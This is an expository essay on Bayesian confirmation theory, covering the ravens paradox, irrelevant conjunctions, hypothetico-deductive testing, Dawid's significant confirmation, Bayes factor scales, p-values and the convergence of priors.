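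James Woodward argued by analogy that learning that all ravens are black should not change one's estimate of how many ravens there are, just as learning that all masses obey the inverse square law should not change one's estimate of how many masses there are. Richard Swinburne argued that learning the raven hypothesis should make us expect more black things and fewer ravens. Vranas thinks that neither has shown what a rational person must believe. Having no reason to change the estimate does not mean one should keep it, since changing it and keeping it may both be permissible. In that case, reasonable people may differ about whether a white shoe confirms the hypothesis at all.

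Fitelson and Hawthorne reply by proving something weaker from weaker assumptions. They leave open whether the white shoe confirms the hypothesis, and ask only when a black raven does more for it. Let r be the number of non-black objects per raven if the hypothesis is true, q the same number if it is false, and p the share of ravens that are black if it is false. Then the Bayes factor of a black raven, divided by that of a non-black non-raven, is

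[q − (1 − p)] / (p × r)

In the example, r and q are both 900,000 and p is 0.9, which gives 1.11. If r equals q, the black raven always raises the hypothesis's probability more, as long as non-black things outnumber ravens. This holds even if ravens and non-black things are both far more common when the hypothesis is true, provided they increase in the same proportion. Small differences between r and q don't change the result. With p at 0.9, the black raven raises the probability more until r exceeds q by about 11%.

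Fitelson and Hawthorne's condition can fail. I. J. Good imagined that there are either 100 ravens, all black, or 1,001 ravens, of which 1,000 are black and one is white, and that there are also a million other birds either way. Someone draws a bird at random and gets a black raven. This is about ten times more probable if there are 1,001 ravens, so it counts strongly against the hypothesis that all ravens are black. A white goose would have been better evidence for that hypothesis. Good's example refutes the principle that an instance confirms a generalization whatever else one knows. In ordinary circumstances, nobody thinks that ravens would be ten times rarer if they were all black, so the condition is easy to accept.

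Their reply explains why ornithologists should look at ravens, but it doesn't justify the claim that the white shoe confirms the hypothesis a little. They point out that approximate independence follows if we suppose that a single non-black non-raven makes hardly any difference. That may be reasonable to suppose, but the standard answer was meant to explain why the difference is so small.

Karmon (2026), in *Have Bayesians Solved the Paradox of the Ravens?*, argues that negligible effects can add up, and we see a great many shoes. Under the assumptions of the worked example, random draws produce about 900,000 non-black non-ravens for every black raven. Each has a Bayes factor of 1.0000001, but together they multiply to about 1.105, nearly as much as the 1.11 from the raven. By this reasoning, Karmon's late grandmother, who was more than twice his age and supposedly never saw a raven, had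 better evidence about their colour than he does. To keep the combined contribution of the other objects below 1%, we would have to believe that if not all ravens are black, almost none are. Karmon concludes that a white shoe must contribute nothing, and that Bayesians have not solved the paradox.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on random sampling. If a tenth of ravens were not black, someone who drew 900,000 non-black objects at random from the whole world would have nearly a 10% chance of drawing one of those ravens, so drawing none would be real evidence. But the grandmother did not draw objects at random. Someone who looks around her living room knows beforehand that she will find shoes and no ravens, so she learns nothing about ravens from the colours of the shoes, as Hempel said.

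### Adding something irrelevant to a theory

The white shoe's effect is tiny because it barely tests the hypothesis. Evidence can substantially raise the probability of a theory that has an irrelevant claim attached to it. In the eclipse example, the astronomer gave general relativity a probability of 0.2 and the bending of light a probability of 0.4. If the claim that the Milky Way contains an even number of stars has a probability of 0.5, the combination of general relativity and this claim has a prior of 0.1. Since general relativity entails that light bends, so does the combination, and observing this raises the combination's probability to 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

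The result doesn't require entailment. If X is independent of H, of E and of the two together, then

P(H and X|E) = P(H|E) × P(X)

If a claim X is unrelated to both a theory H and the evidence E, the probability of H and X together given E is P(H | E) × P(X). This is greater than their prior probability, P(H) × P(X), whenever E confirms H. Evidence that confirms a theory therefore also confirms the combination of that theory with any unrelated claim.

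Bayesians usually appeal to the size of the increase, as they do with ravens. The evidence confirms the combination, but less than it confirms the theory alone. In the example, the probability of the combination rises by 0.15 and that of general relativity by 0.3, and the Bayes factors are 3 and 4. On the ratio measure, however, the two are confirmed equally, because both probabilities grow by a factor of 2.5. That is one reason few philosophers still favour this measure.

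How good the answer is depends on how we measure confirmation. If X has a probability of one in a thousand, the probability of the combination rises from 0.0002 to 0.0005. The difference of 0.0003 is suitably small, but the Bayes factor is still 2.5, and it will not fall below that however improbable X is. So someone who measures confirmation by the Bayes factor has to say that the eclipse supports relativity plus an absurd claim more than half as strongly as it supports relativity alone.

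It seems more relevant that X itself becomes no more probable. The probability that the number of stars is even was 0.5 before the eclipse and is 0.5 afterwards. The philosopher of science Gerhard Schurz builds on this idea, calling it pseudo-confirmation when a theory becomes more probable only because the evidence has verified part of its content. Genuine confirmation requires the evidence to raise the probability of what the theory claims beyond the evidence.

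Schurz criticizes a form of creationism that can accommodate any fact by adding that the creator wanted it so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gives a probability of 0.1 to there being a creator who settles how light behaves, and 0.4 to starlight bending, whether or not there is such a creator. "A creator made starlight bend" then has a prior probability of 0.04, which rises to 0.1 when the astronomers report from the eclipse that starlight bends. If they had reported the opposite, "a creator made starlight travel straight" would have risen from 0.06 to 0.1. Either report makes one creationist theory more than 1.5 times as probable as before, but leaves the probability that there is a creator at 0.1.

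General relativity predicts that heavy bodies slow nearby clocks as well as bend light. If the astronomer thinks the slowing is improbable unless the theory is true, observing the bending of light makes the slowing more probable too, even though the eclipse observations didn't test it.

Schurz's distinction requires a way to identify the part of a theory that goes beyond the evidence, which is hard. Karl Popper and David Miller argued in 1983 that this part is the statement "H or not E". Its probability always falls when a theory's prediction comes true, unless the theory or the outcome was already certain. In the astronomer's case it falls from 0.8 to 0.5. They concluded that evidence never supports anything beyond itself. But a statement can be divided into parts in many ways, and Okasha and Thébault, following Michael Redhead, note in *Is there a Bayesian justification of hypothetico-deductive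 inference?* that this kind of division has no special standing. The claim about clocks is a more natural candidate, and its probability rises. Schurz also has to supply a general rule for picking out natural parts.

### Do Bayesians justify testing theories by their predictions?

Scientists often use the hypothetico-deductive method, in which they deduce a prediction from a theory, check it, and trust the theory more if the prediction comes true. This looks like a fallacy, since a false theory can make true predictions. Many Bayesians claim to have justified the method, because a theory's probability rises whenever something uncertain that it entails turns out to be true.

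This achievement is limited because the same argument applies to the earlier examples of relativity with an even number of stars and the creator who made starlight bend. The argument guarantees a rise in probability but doesn't show whether the untested parts of the theory have become more credible, which is usually what scientists want to know.

As the physicist Pierre Duhem stressed, a theory usually entails an observation only together with auxiliary assumptions, for instance about how the instruments work. A successful prediction then confirms the combination, but the probability of the theory itself may not rise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how defenders of the particle theory of light kept adjusting their other assumptions to recover facts that the wave theory had predicted. The adjusted theories entailed those facts too, but scientists recognized that the adjustments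 were repairing weaknesses. Bayesians can respond by going beyond the simple argument about entailment and assigning probabilities to the auxiliary assumptions as well, so that a contrived one makes the combination much less probable.

Okasha and Thébault develop a further objection, which Bas van Fraassen had raised in passing in 1985. Scientists who check a prediction usually learn more than the fact that it came true. Conditionalization requires them to use everything they learned, and the extra information can reverse the verdict.

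They illustrate this with five guests who leave a party. The theory is that every guest takes someone else's hat. An observer outside learns that the first four guests have done so, as the theory predicts. If the guests picked hats at random, this raises the theory's probability from 0.37 to 0.83. But suppose the observer also learns that the first two guests swapped hats with each other, and so did the next two. The prediction is still true, but the fifth guest must have his own hat, so the theory is false.

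A similar case in physics is the theory of the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. The theory entailed that light travels at a constant speed relative to the ether. As Okasha and Thébault read it, the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 implied that the speed was constant relative to both the ether and the moving Earth. The result thus bore out a central prediction of the theory, though many physicists came to see it as strong evidence against the theory.

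Often the extra information does no harm. If a fire alarm goes off while a physicist reads a dial, she may ignore the alarm when assessing her theory. Okasha and Thébault also consider theories that predict a range of values. Earlier data and the theory of the Higgs particle together implied a mass between 115 and 141 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), and in 2012 experimenters found that the mass was between 125 and 127 GeV. If every value in the predicted range was equally probable, both in general and assuming the theory is true, it makes no difference if we treat the experimenters as having learned only that the mass lay in that range.

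Without such a condition it can make a large difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a physicist gives the theory a probability of 0.5, spread evenly over the 26 GeV range. She gives 0.1 to a rival theory that predicts a mass between 125 and 127 GeV, and 0.4 to there being no such particle. Learning only that the particle exists within the wider range would raise her probability for the first theory from 0.5 to 0.83. Learning the measured mass would instead lower it from 0.5 to 0.28, because the rival's prediction is more precise.

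Okasha and Thébault conclude that Bayesians have oversold their justification, since the simple pattern it covers is rare in real science. The simple argument works when a measurement is less precise than the prediction, because the theory then entails everything the scientist has learned. In other cases a Bayesian must ask how probable each theory made the full result. The physicist in the example can do this, since she has only three possibilities and has assigned each a probability.

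## Significant confirmation: substantial posteriors from a wide range of priors

Evidence can make a theory several times more probable and still leave everyone who doubted it with good reason to keep doubting. Dawid calls confirmation significant if it "can lead to substantial probabilities" for a theory's viability "even when starting with ...". A theory is viable, roughly, if it agrees with all the data that could be collected under certain conditions.

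Dawid wants this stronger notion because an argument can raise a theory's probability without mattering to science. In ordinary experimental work, Bayesians can leave that problem to the experimenters, who agree in advance how extreme their data must be before they claim a discovery. A philosopher can then say that the result confirmed the theory without saying how probable the theory is. Arguments for an untested theory have no such agreed threshold, so he concludes that anyone who relies on them must make it plausible that the posterior itself is fairly high, though he doesn't expect exact numbers.

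In a footnote, he adds that significant confirmation means only that a wide range of priors lead to high posteriors, so it does not guarantee a high posterior. A physicist whose prior for string theory is one in a billion could therefore agree that some finding significantly confirms it and still be almost sure that it is wrong.

Significant confirmation avoids the weakness of absolute confirmation, under which a rise in probability from 0.49 to 0.51 counts but a rise from 0.001 to 0.4 does not. Evidence strong enough for the larger rise would take anyone with a prior above 0.0015 past one half, while evidence just strong enough for the smaller rise would do so only for people whose priors were already close to one half.

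### The lowest prior that is high enough

Dawid gives no formula, but the odds form of Bayes' theorem allows a reconstruction of what his definition requires. Let t be the probability that counts as substantial, and B the Bayes factor of the evidence. The posterior odds are B times the prior odds, and they must reach t/(1 − t). The prior odds must therefore be at least t/(1 − t) divided by B. Written as a probability, this is

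lowest prior = t / [t + B(1 − t)]

| Bayes factor | Lowest prior for a posterior of 0.5 | For 0.9 | For 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.083 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0089 | 0.019 |

The positive mammogram, with its Bayes factor of 10, makes cancer more probable than not for any woman whose prior was above 9.1%. The women in the screening example started at only 1%. A woman whose doctor had already found a lump might start at 20%, and the same result would raise that to 71%.

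The definition leaves two numbers open. One is the threshold t, and the other is how low a prior the evidence must be able to lift to it. If we call that prior p, the Bayes factor has to be at least

[t / (1 − t)] × [(1 − p) / p]

Raising a probability from 10% to 50% takes a Bayes factor of only 9, while raising it from 1% to 95% takes 1,881. Two physicists could agree that some evidence has a Bayes factor of 50 but disagree about whether it is significant, and Dawid's definition would not settle their disagreement.

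Dawid's main text requires the evidence to produce a substantial posterior from low priors, while his footnote requires it to do so from a wide range of priors. These are different requirements. With a Bayes factor of 3 and a threshold of one half, every prior from 0.25 upwards gives a high enough posterior. That range covers three quarters of the scale but includes no very low priors. Half of all possible priors are already above one half, and even irrelevant evidence leaves them there, so it makes more sense to count only the priors that the evidence lifts across the threshold. Whatever the threshold, the highest odds among these priors are the lowest odds multiplied by the Bayes factor. For example, a Bayes factor of 100 lifts priors with odds between 1 to 100 and 1 to 1 across a threshold of one half.

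### Several rivals

For a theory with a single rival, significant confirmation is just a large Bayes factor. But most theories have many rivals, and then the Bayes factor depends on how a person divides her belief among them. Suppose that a theory H and one of its rivals both predict the evidence with certainty, while every other rival gives it a probability of 1%.

| Good rival's share of the belief in "not H" | Probability of the evidence if H is false | Bayes factor | Lowest prior for a posterior of 0.5 |
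|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.505 | 2 | 0.34 |
| 10% | 0.109 | 9 | 0.098 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 50 | 0.020 |
| 0% | 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |

People in different rows agree about what every hypothesis predicts and disagree only about how probable one rival was before the evidence, yet the evidence supports the theory strongly for some of them and barely at all for others. The evidence also cannot change how probable the theory is relative to the good rival, since both predicted it equally well. The theory can therefore reach a probability above one half only if it started out more probable than that rival. Dawid acknowledges the problem in his own case, where physicists' failure to find alternatives to a theory might mean that few exist or that the physicists were not clever enough to find them.

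Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, give an example in which a coin lands heads five times in a row. That result is 32 times as probable if the coin has two heads as if the tosses are fair, but only 1.17 times as probable if the tosser's technique slightly favours heads. Suppose these are the only ways the tosses could be unfair. Someone who thinks the two equally likely will get a Bayes factor of about 17 in favour of unfairness. If she instead gives the two-headed coin only 1% of her belief in unfairness, the Bayes factor will be about 1.5.

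The same difficulty arises when a single hypothesis leaves the size of an effect open. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine experiments on whether people can sense future events, and eight had statistically significant results. Bartelborth (2013), in *How Strong is the Confirmation of a Hypothesis by Significant Data*, recounts the argument that followed. Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for the experiments, and only one favoured precognition by a factor above 3, at 5.9. Several favoured chance, one by a factor of 7.6. Bem and his colleagues replied that this analysis gave too much probability to implausibly large effects, so the precognition hypothesis predicted the small observed effects badly. When they assumed smaller effects and multiplied the nine Bayes factors together, they got extremely strong evidence for precognition. Wagenmakers and colleagues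 rejected this calculation, and a large replication study later found no evidence of precognition.

For confirmation to be significant, the theory should reach a substantial probability under most reasonable ways of dividing belief among its rivals. A large Bayes factor is therefore not enough if it depends on one particular division. This requirement is stricter than the formula for the lowest prior, which treats B as fixed while the theory's prior varies.

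### Scales of evidence

Statisticians have long tried to define how large a Bayes factor must be to count as strong evidence. Harold Jeffreys, who developed the method in the 1930s, drew up a scale with five labels, which Robert Kass and Adrian Raftery later revised. In *A scale of interpretation for likelihood ratios and Bayes factors*, Dudbridge (2022) compares these two scales with two others and finds that they set different thresholds for "strong" evidence. The last two columns of the table below show how the same evidence changes the probabilities assigned by people with different priors.

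| Bayes factor | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Posterior from a prior of 10% | Posterior from a prior of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | barely worth mentioning | barely worth mentioning | 18% | 0.2% |
| 5 | substantial | positive | 36% | 0.5% |
| 15 | strong | positive | 63% | 1.5% |
| 50 | very strong | strong | 85% | 5% |
| 120 | decisive | strong | 93% | 11% |
| 200 | decisive | very strong | 96% | 17% |

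Evidence that Jeffreys calls "substantial" may thus fail to give a hypothesis what Dawid calls a substantial probability. Even "decisive" evidence can leave a hypothesis that started at 0.1% probably false. The labels work best for people who start at even odds, the case Jeffreys had in mind. Kass and Raftery (1995) explain in *Bayes Factors* that he introduced the Bayes factor as the posterior odds of a hypothesis whose prior is one half.

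Using the labels without a prior can be dangerous. Colquhoun (2017), in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values*, describes an artificial legal case in which the evidence has a Bayes factor of 250 in favour of guilt. That is well into Jeffreys's top category and sounds beyond reasonable doubt, but the prior odds of guilt were 1 in 1,000, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of innocence.

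*How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) argues that Jeffreys's cut-offs lack a good justification and questions whether equal Bayes factors mean equally strong evidence in very different contexts. They do in the sense that a Bayes factor of 50 always multiplies the odds by 50, but it doesn't always justify the same conclusion, as words such as "decisive" suggest it does. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) makes a similar complaint and adds that repeating an experiment may give different data and so a different Bayes factor. Fixed cut-offs can also mislead in cosmology. In a test described in *Is the Jeffreys' scale a reliable tool for Bayesian model comparison* (2012), Jeffreys's scale favoured simple polynomials over the correct exponential model.

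Dudbridge proposes replacing the labels with units. Evidence changes a probability most when the probability is near one half, and this effect falls off most sharply at 0.211 and 0.789. He therefore calls a belief "weaker" if its probability is between 0.5 and 0.789, and "stronger" if it is higher. One unit of evidence is a Bayes factor of 3.73, just enough to turn any weaker belief into a stronger one. Two units, a Bayes factor of 13.9, raise any probability above 0.211 past 0.789, and three units, a Bayes factor of 52, do the same for any probability above 0.067.

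This comes close to Dawid's idea, because it measures evidence by which priors the evidence can raise to which posteriors. It also supplies the threshold that Dawid leaves unspecified. However, 0.789 comes from the shape of a mathematical curve, and a scientist deciding whether to trust a theory has no obvious reason to use it as the threshold. Dudbridge offers it only as a guide.

### How sceptical must a doubter be?

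The formula for the lowest prior is an example of reverse-Bayes analysis, in which statisticians choose a posterior and calculate the prior needed to reach it. *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis* (Held, Matthews and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 1950 book by I. J. Good, who applied it to extrasensory perception.

Good imagined a person trying to guess a series of random digits from 0 to 9. If extrasensory perception guarantees success, each correct guess is ten times as probable with it as by chance, so n correct guesses in a row have a Bayes factor of 10^n in its favor. After three correct guesses, someone can still think extrasensory perception improbable if their prior odds for it were below 1 in 1,000. After twenty, their prior odds must have been below 1 in 10^20. People who could never agree on a prior might still agree on which priors a given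 result would overcome.

The calculation that makes twenty correct guesses seem to be significant confirmation by any standard includes only one rival to extrasensory perception, chance. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million probability that the guesser has secretly seen the digits. Cheating predicts twenty correct guesses as well as extrasensory perception does, so the Bayes factor falls from 10^20 to about a million. More correct guesses would hardly increase it. Anyone who thought cheating more likely than extrasensory perception before the guesses should still think so afterwards.

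Robert Matthews developed a version for medical trials, where the question is usually how large an effect is. His method starts from a statistically significant result and calculates how strongly someone must have expected little or no effect beforehand to remain unconvinced by it. Held and colleagues apply it to the RECOVERY trial of corticosteroids in hospital patients with COVID-19. Of the 324 patients who received steroids, 95 died, compared with 283 of the 683 who did not. Steroids cut the odds of death by an estimated 41%.

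To resist this result, a doctor would have to have been 95% sure beforehand that steroids would lower the odds of death by no more than 16% and raise them by no more than 19%. She could then still consider "no effect" plausible after seeing the data. Held and colleagues also express this scepticism as an imaginary earlier trial with 1,038 patients and 389 deaths in each group. Such a trial would be twice the size of the real one, so a doctor without comparable evidence would find it hard to justify her doubts. When they combined RECOVERY with six other trials, the estimated benefit shrank to 34%, but the evidence became harder to resist. A sceptic would now need to have been 95% sure that steroids lowered the odds by no more than 12%.

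Results that are only just statistically significant are much easier to doubt. According to *The Assessment of Intrinsic Credibility and a New Argument for p<0.005* (2018), a fairly vague expectation of no effect is enough to make them unconvincing.

Working backwards calculates a prior but leaves open whether anyone should hold it, so a person who relies on that prior has to defend it with other evidence. Some statisticians object that the method lets people cheat by choosing whichever prior gives the answer they want, which would be a fair complaint if the method recommended the prior it calculates. Dawid's definition also raises the question of whether anyone should hold the priors in its range, since a range of only unreasonable priors would be useless to a scientist.

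### Statistical significance is something else

Significant confirmation is unrelated to statistical significance, which is based on the p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the actual data if there is no real effect. In many fields, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Many people take this to mean that the odds of a real effect are at least 19 to 1, which is the mistake Rovelli made about the Higgs particle.

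A p-value also doesn't depend on how well any other hypothesis predicts the data. The five heads in a row have a p-value of 0.031. If the fifth toss had landed tails, the p-value would have been an unremarkable 0.187, even though a single tail proves the coin doesn't have two heads.

There is no fixed rate of exchange between p-values and Bayes factors, but there are limits. Thomas Sellke and colleagues showed that, under a wide range of assumptions about the size of the effect, the Bayes factor in favour of an effect is at most

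1 / (−e × p × ln p)

for p-values below about 0.37, where e is about 2.718 and ln is the natural logarithm. For a p-value of 0.05, this is 2.46. Someone who thought an effect as likely as not would end up at most 71% sure of it.

Colquhoun gets a similar result for a typical experiment, comparing two groups of 16 people when the true difference is one standard deviation. He finds a Bayes factor of 2.76 for a p-value of 0.05. To be 95% sure that the effect is real, a researcher would need to have been 87% sure before the experiment. For a p-value of 0.01 the required prior is 55%, and for 0.001, where the Bayes factor is about 100, it is 16%. Colquhoun recommends reporting this prior alongside the p-value, so that readers can judge whether it is reasonable.

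In 2017, 72 researchers proposed lowering the usual p-value threshold for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. They estimated that a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of between 2.5 and 3.4, and one of 0.005 to between 14 and 26. They also cited evidence that psychologists test about ten nonexistent effects for every real one. With prior odds of 1 to 10, a p-value of 0.05 gives an effect a probability of at most about 25%, while one of 0.005 gives it a probability of between 58% and 72%. By Dawid's standard, the proposal would replace a threshold that leaves a typical hypothesis improbable with one that makes it more probable than not.

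The proposal is still controversial. Critics quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XV* objected that the Bayes factor thresholds used to justify it are just as arbitrary as the old p-value threshold. They are, and so is any number one might choose for Dawid's "substantial" probability. But whatever the threshold, a p-value of 0.05 can multiply the odds by at most about 3.

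Machete (2026) defends significance tests in *Statistical Significance Revisited*. He replies that they were meant to limit how often researchers mistakenly report an effect, never to compare hypotheses. He also argues that p-values seem to exaggerate the evidence only because Bayesians put a large share of the prior probability on the effect being exactly zero. If they spread it smoothly over all possible values, he says, Bayesian results would largely agree with p-values.

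He is right that the question matters. Aust and colleagues note that when researchers assume that an effect exists and ask only about its direction, the one-sided p-value is approximately the probability that the true direction is the opposite of the one observed. A two-sided p-value of 0.05 then gives odds of about 39 to 1 in favour of the observed direction. But the same data give odds of at most about 2.5 to 1 that there is an effect, if an effect and no effect were equally probable beforehand. Researchers running a drug trial may need to know only the direction of an effect, but someone who doubts that precognition exists is asking whether there is any effect.

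Aust and colleagues also show that the same p-value is weaker evidence for an effect in a larger sample. When p is below 0.10, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is roughly 3 × p × √n, where n is the effective sample size, under a standard assumption about how large effects tend to be. A p-value of 0.05 from a sample of 100 gives 1.5, which slightly favours no effect. A p-value of 0.01 favours an effect by 3.65 to 1 in a sample of 50, but favours no effect by almost the same amount in a sample of 10,000, because a real effect of ordinary size would usually produce a far smaller p-value in such a large sample. They tested the underlying method on 704 published results, and it came close to the Bayes factors from a fuller calculation except in very small samples.

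Even so, p-values and Bayes factors often lead to the same conclusion. *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) describes a replication of a study of stereotypes and mathematics scores. The replication found almost the same difference as the original, with a p-value of 0.02 and a Bayes factor of 4.5, so both measures pointed to an effect. Another study had reported that holding something warm makes people more generous. A replication with 861 people found no statistically significant effect, and the data favoured no effect over the predicted one by 25 to 1.

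But a p-value above the threshold cannot by itself show whether the data favour no effect or are inconclusive. A third replication tested whether people who recall behaving unethically judge a room to be darker. It had a better than 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, and its p-value was 0.87. Dienes and Mclatchie still consider the result inconclusive.

None of these conversions is definitive. In *A response to critiques of ‘The reproducibility of research’* (2019), Colquhoun conceded that there are endless ways to calculate the probability that a statistically significant result is false, and that his own choice was arbitrary, though reasonable and simple.

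Particle physicists use a much stricter standard, 5 sigma, which corresponds to a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. For that p-value, Sellke's formula gives a maximum Bayes factor of about 80,000, which would raise a prior of 1 in 4,000 to 95%. But the formula covers only the possibility that chance produced the signal. If a physicist thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that faulty equipment would produce the same signal without a new particle, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1,000, however small the p-value is.

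## How far the result depends on the prior

Many Bayesians answer criticism of priors by pointing to the long run. Several theorems show that if two people keep learning from the same evidence, their opinions should come together however far apart they began. But the theorems concern an endless supply of evidence, and a scientist who has to judge a theory today has only a finite amount.

### What the convergence theorems prove

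*The Problem of the Priors and Alternatives to Bayesianism* (Titelbaum, 2022) illustrates the idea with an urn of ten balls, some black and some white. Two investigators repeatedly draw a ball at random, look at it and put it back. One expects the urn to hold mostly white balls and the other expects mostly black ones, but they agree on how probable drawing a black ball would be for any given mix.

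Suppose there are in fact five black balls, and compare that hypothesis with the alternative of three. Each black draw multiplies the odds in favour of five by 5/3, and each white draw multiplies them by 5/7. After 50 draws of each colour, the odds have grown by a factor of about 6,000. An investigator who started out thinking three black balls a hundred times more probable than five would now favour five by about 61 to 1. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if the draws go on forever, anyone who has not ruled out the true hypothesis will, with probability 1, become ever more certain of it. Investigators who start with different priors therefore come to agree, as long as none of them has ruled out the truth.

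David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a much more general theorem in 1962. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, state it for two people, P and Q, who share a growing stream of evidence that eventually settles every question they have opinions about. The theorem measures their disagreement by the statement on which they differ most:

d(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| for any statement A

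P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if P gives probability 0 to every statement to which Q gives probability 0. When this holds, P must give probability 1 to the disagreement between them shrinking towards zero. If P and Q give probability 0 to exactly the same statements, then both must give probability 1 to the disagreement shrinking in this way.

The condition can easily fail, for example when one person is certain that a coin lands heads half the time in the long run and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both think any finite series of tosses is possible, but no such series can change either person's mind, so d stays at its maximum of 1. For endless sequences of two outcomes, such as coin tosses, *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for opinions to merge.

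Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires people to meet the condition, which they think assumes a lot of initial agreement. The philosopher John Earman suggested that agreeing on what to rule out may be part of what makes a group a scientific community. If so, the theorem applies to scientific communities by definition, but it is an open question whether the people who argue about a given theory form one.

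Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, proved similar results for hypotheses written in a formal language that combines arithmetic with terms for observable properties. The evidence consists of answers to a list of simple yes-or-no questions, and they assume that any two possible worlds differ in the answer to at least one of them. Then, with probability 1, the probability of each true hypothesis tends to 1 and that of each false one tends to 0. Two people who rule out the same things also come to agree on all hypotheses simultaneously.

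The assumption about separating worlds matters for fundamental physics. If two theories predict the same result for every possible observation, no list of observations separates them, so evidence can never change their relative probabilities. The theorems therefore support confidence that inquiry will identify the viable theories, but not that it will identify which of several equally viable theories is true.

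"With probability 1" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. For the urn, it can refer to objective chance. In the more general theorems it refers to the person's own prior, so they show only that a Bayesian must be sure she will reach the truth. Titelbaum wonders how much comfort a sceptic should take from such confidence. Gaifman and Snir describe their theorem as an "inner justification" that does not justify any particular prior. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) makes the guarantee more concrete for priors that a computer could calculate. It identifies the sequences of data on which opinions converge, in a somewhat weaker sense, as those that obey a certain set of statistical laws. But it still assumes the opinions were close enough to begin with.

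### No amount of evidence is enough for every prior

A simulation in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives an idea of how fast opinions converge. Two people watch the same coin, which lands heads 65% of the time. Before the first toss, one gives heads a probability of 11% and the other 89%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for heads on the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but the largest disagreement, d, is still 0.23. For example, one would give a probability of roughly 0.4 that the coin's long-run share of heads is above about 64%, while the other would give roughly 0.6. In this example, d shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so getting it down to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

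That estimate is possible because coin tossing is simple and both priors are known. Gaifman and Snir warn that nobody can estimate how long the long run is without further assumptions. A case in which each new piece of evidence doubles the odds of a theory shows why.

| Prior | Pieces of evidence needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 1% | 11 |
| One in a million | 25 |
| One in 10^30 | 104 |

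For any prior above zero, some amount of evidence is enough, but the amount needed has no upper limit because the prior can be arbitrarily close to zero.

Titelbaum makes the more general point that if a finite body of evidence neither proves nor refutes a hypothesis, any posterior strictly between 0 and 1 can be reached from some coherent prior. For example, someone who gives a theory a prior probability of one in a trillion, then sees evidence with a Bayes factor of a billion in its favor, should still be 99.9% sure that the theory is false.

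If significant confirmation meant reaching a substantial probability from every prior between 0 and 1, only proof would provide it. Dawid's "wide range" of priors therefore has to leave some out. Anyone who claims that evidence significantly confirms a theory has to explain which priors are too low to take seriously, and why.

Shared evidence can even increase disagreement. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who give some claim G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. A fair coin, unconnected with G, is about to land. Both people give a probability of one half to the statement "either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails". Then they see the coin land heads. The statement is now true exactly when G is, so one person gives it 0.1 and the other 0.9, though neither has made a mistake.

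Evidence makes the more doubtful of two people more doubtful and the more confident one more confident exactly when its Bayes factor is below 1 for the first and above 1 for the second. If they agree on the likelihoods, their opinions can't move in opposite directions, but the gap between them can still widen. A Bayes factor of 10, for example, takes priors of 1% and 50% to about 9% and 91%. Opposite movements are a real danger for fundamental theories, because P(E|not-H) depends on how a person weights the rivals. Nielsen and Stewart also mention a well-known 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same conflicting studies and both became more convinced of their own view. The coin example shows that polarization alone does not prove irrationality, although people often assume it does.

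### Norton's objection

John Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, thinks priors pose a more basic problem than slow convergence. Conditionalization only removes some possibilities and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so a complete prior already fixes how a person will respond to any evidence she could receive. Norton concludes that no prior can be a neutral starting point from which the evidence alone determines what she should believe.

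He also argues that probabilities cannot represent complete ignorance. Suppose space consists of infinitely many identical cubes, and a single hydrogen atom will appear in one of them. We have no reason to favour any cube, and any numbering of them is arbitrary. If we divide the cubes into four infinite groups, we can pair off the cubes in any two groups one to one. Swapping the pairs should change nothing, so the four groups must be equally probable, and each must have probability 1/4. But we can also pair off the cubes in the first group with those in the other three combined. By the same reasoning, the first group must have probability 1/2, which contradicts the first result.

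Norton's most direct challenge is that however much evidence we have collected for a hypothesis, a "mischief maker" can choose priors that bring its posterior as close to 0 or 1 as he likes. Norton argues that after any finite amount of evidence, a posterior is an unknown mixture of what the evidence supports and what the person happened to believe beforehand.

Objective Bayesians reply that only one prior is rational in a given state of knowledge, so the mischief maker is wrong. They must then say which prior that is. One proposal is to treat all possibilities alike, but the cube example shows that this is not always possible. Norton adds that if no prior is neutral, the one rational prior must contain information that no evidence supports. The alternative is to apply Bayesian methods only after learning enough by other means to choose a prior, but then those methods do not fully account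 for evidence.

Subjective Bayesians accept that rational people may have different priors, but Titelbaum stresses that this doesn't make priors mere whims. A prior may reflect the accepted practices of a discipline, or a considered balance between a theory's simplicity and its strength. Conditionalization also forbids people to switch priors because they dislike the conclusion the evidence is leading them to. Subjective Bayesians can also add requirements beyond the rules of probability, for instance that beliefs respect known frequencies. The philosopher Patrick Suppes gave the example of a man who has bought grapes at a shop fifteen times and never got rotten ones. If he knows nothing else about the shop, it would be unreasonable for him to give a probability of 2/3 to the next grapes being rotten, though the rules of probability alone allow it.

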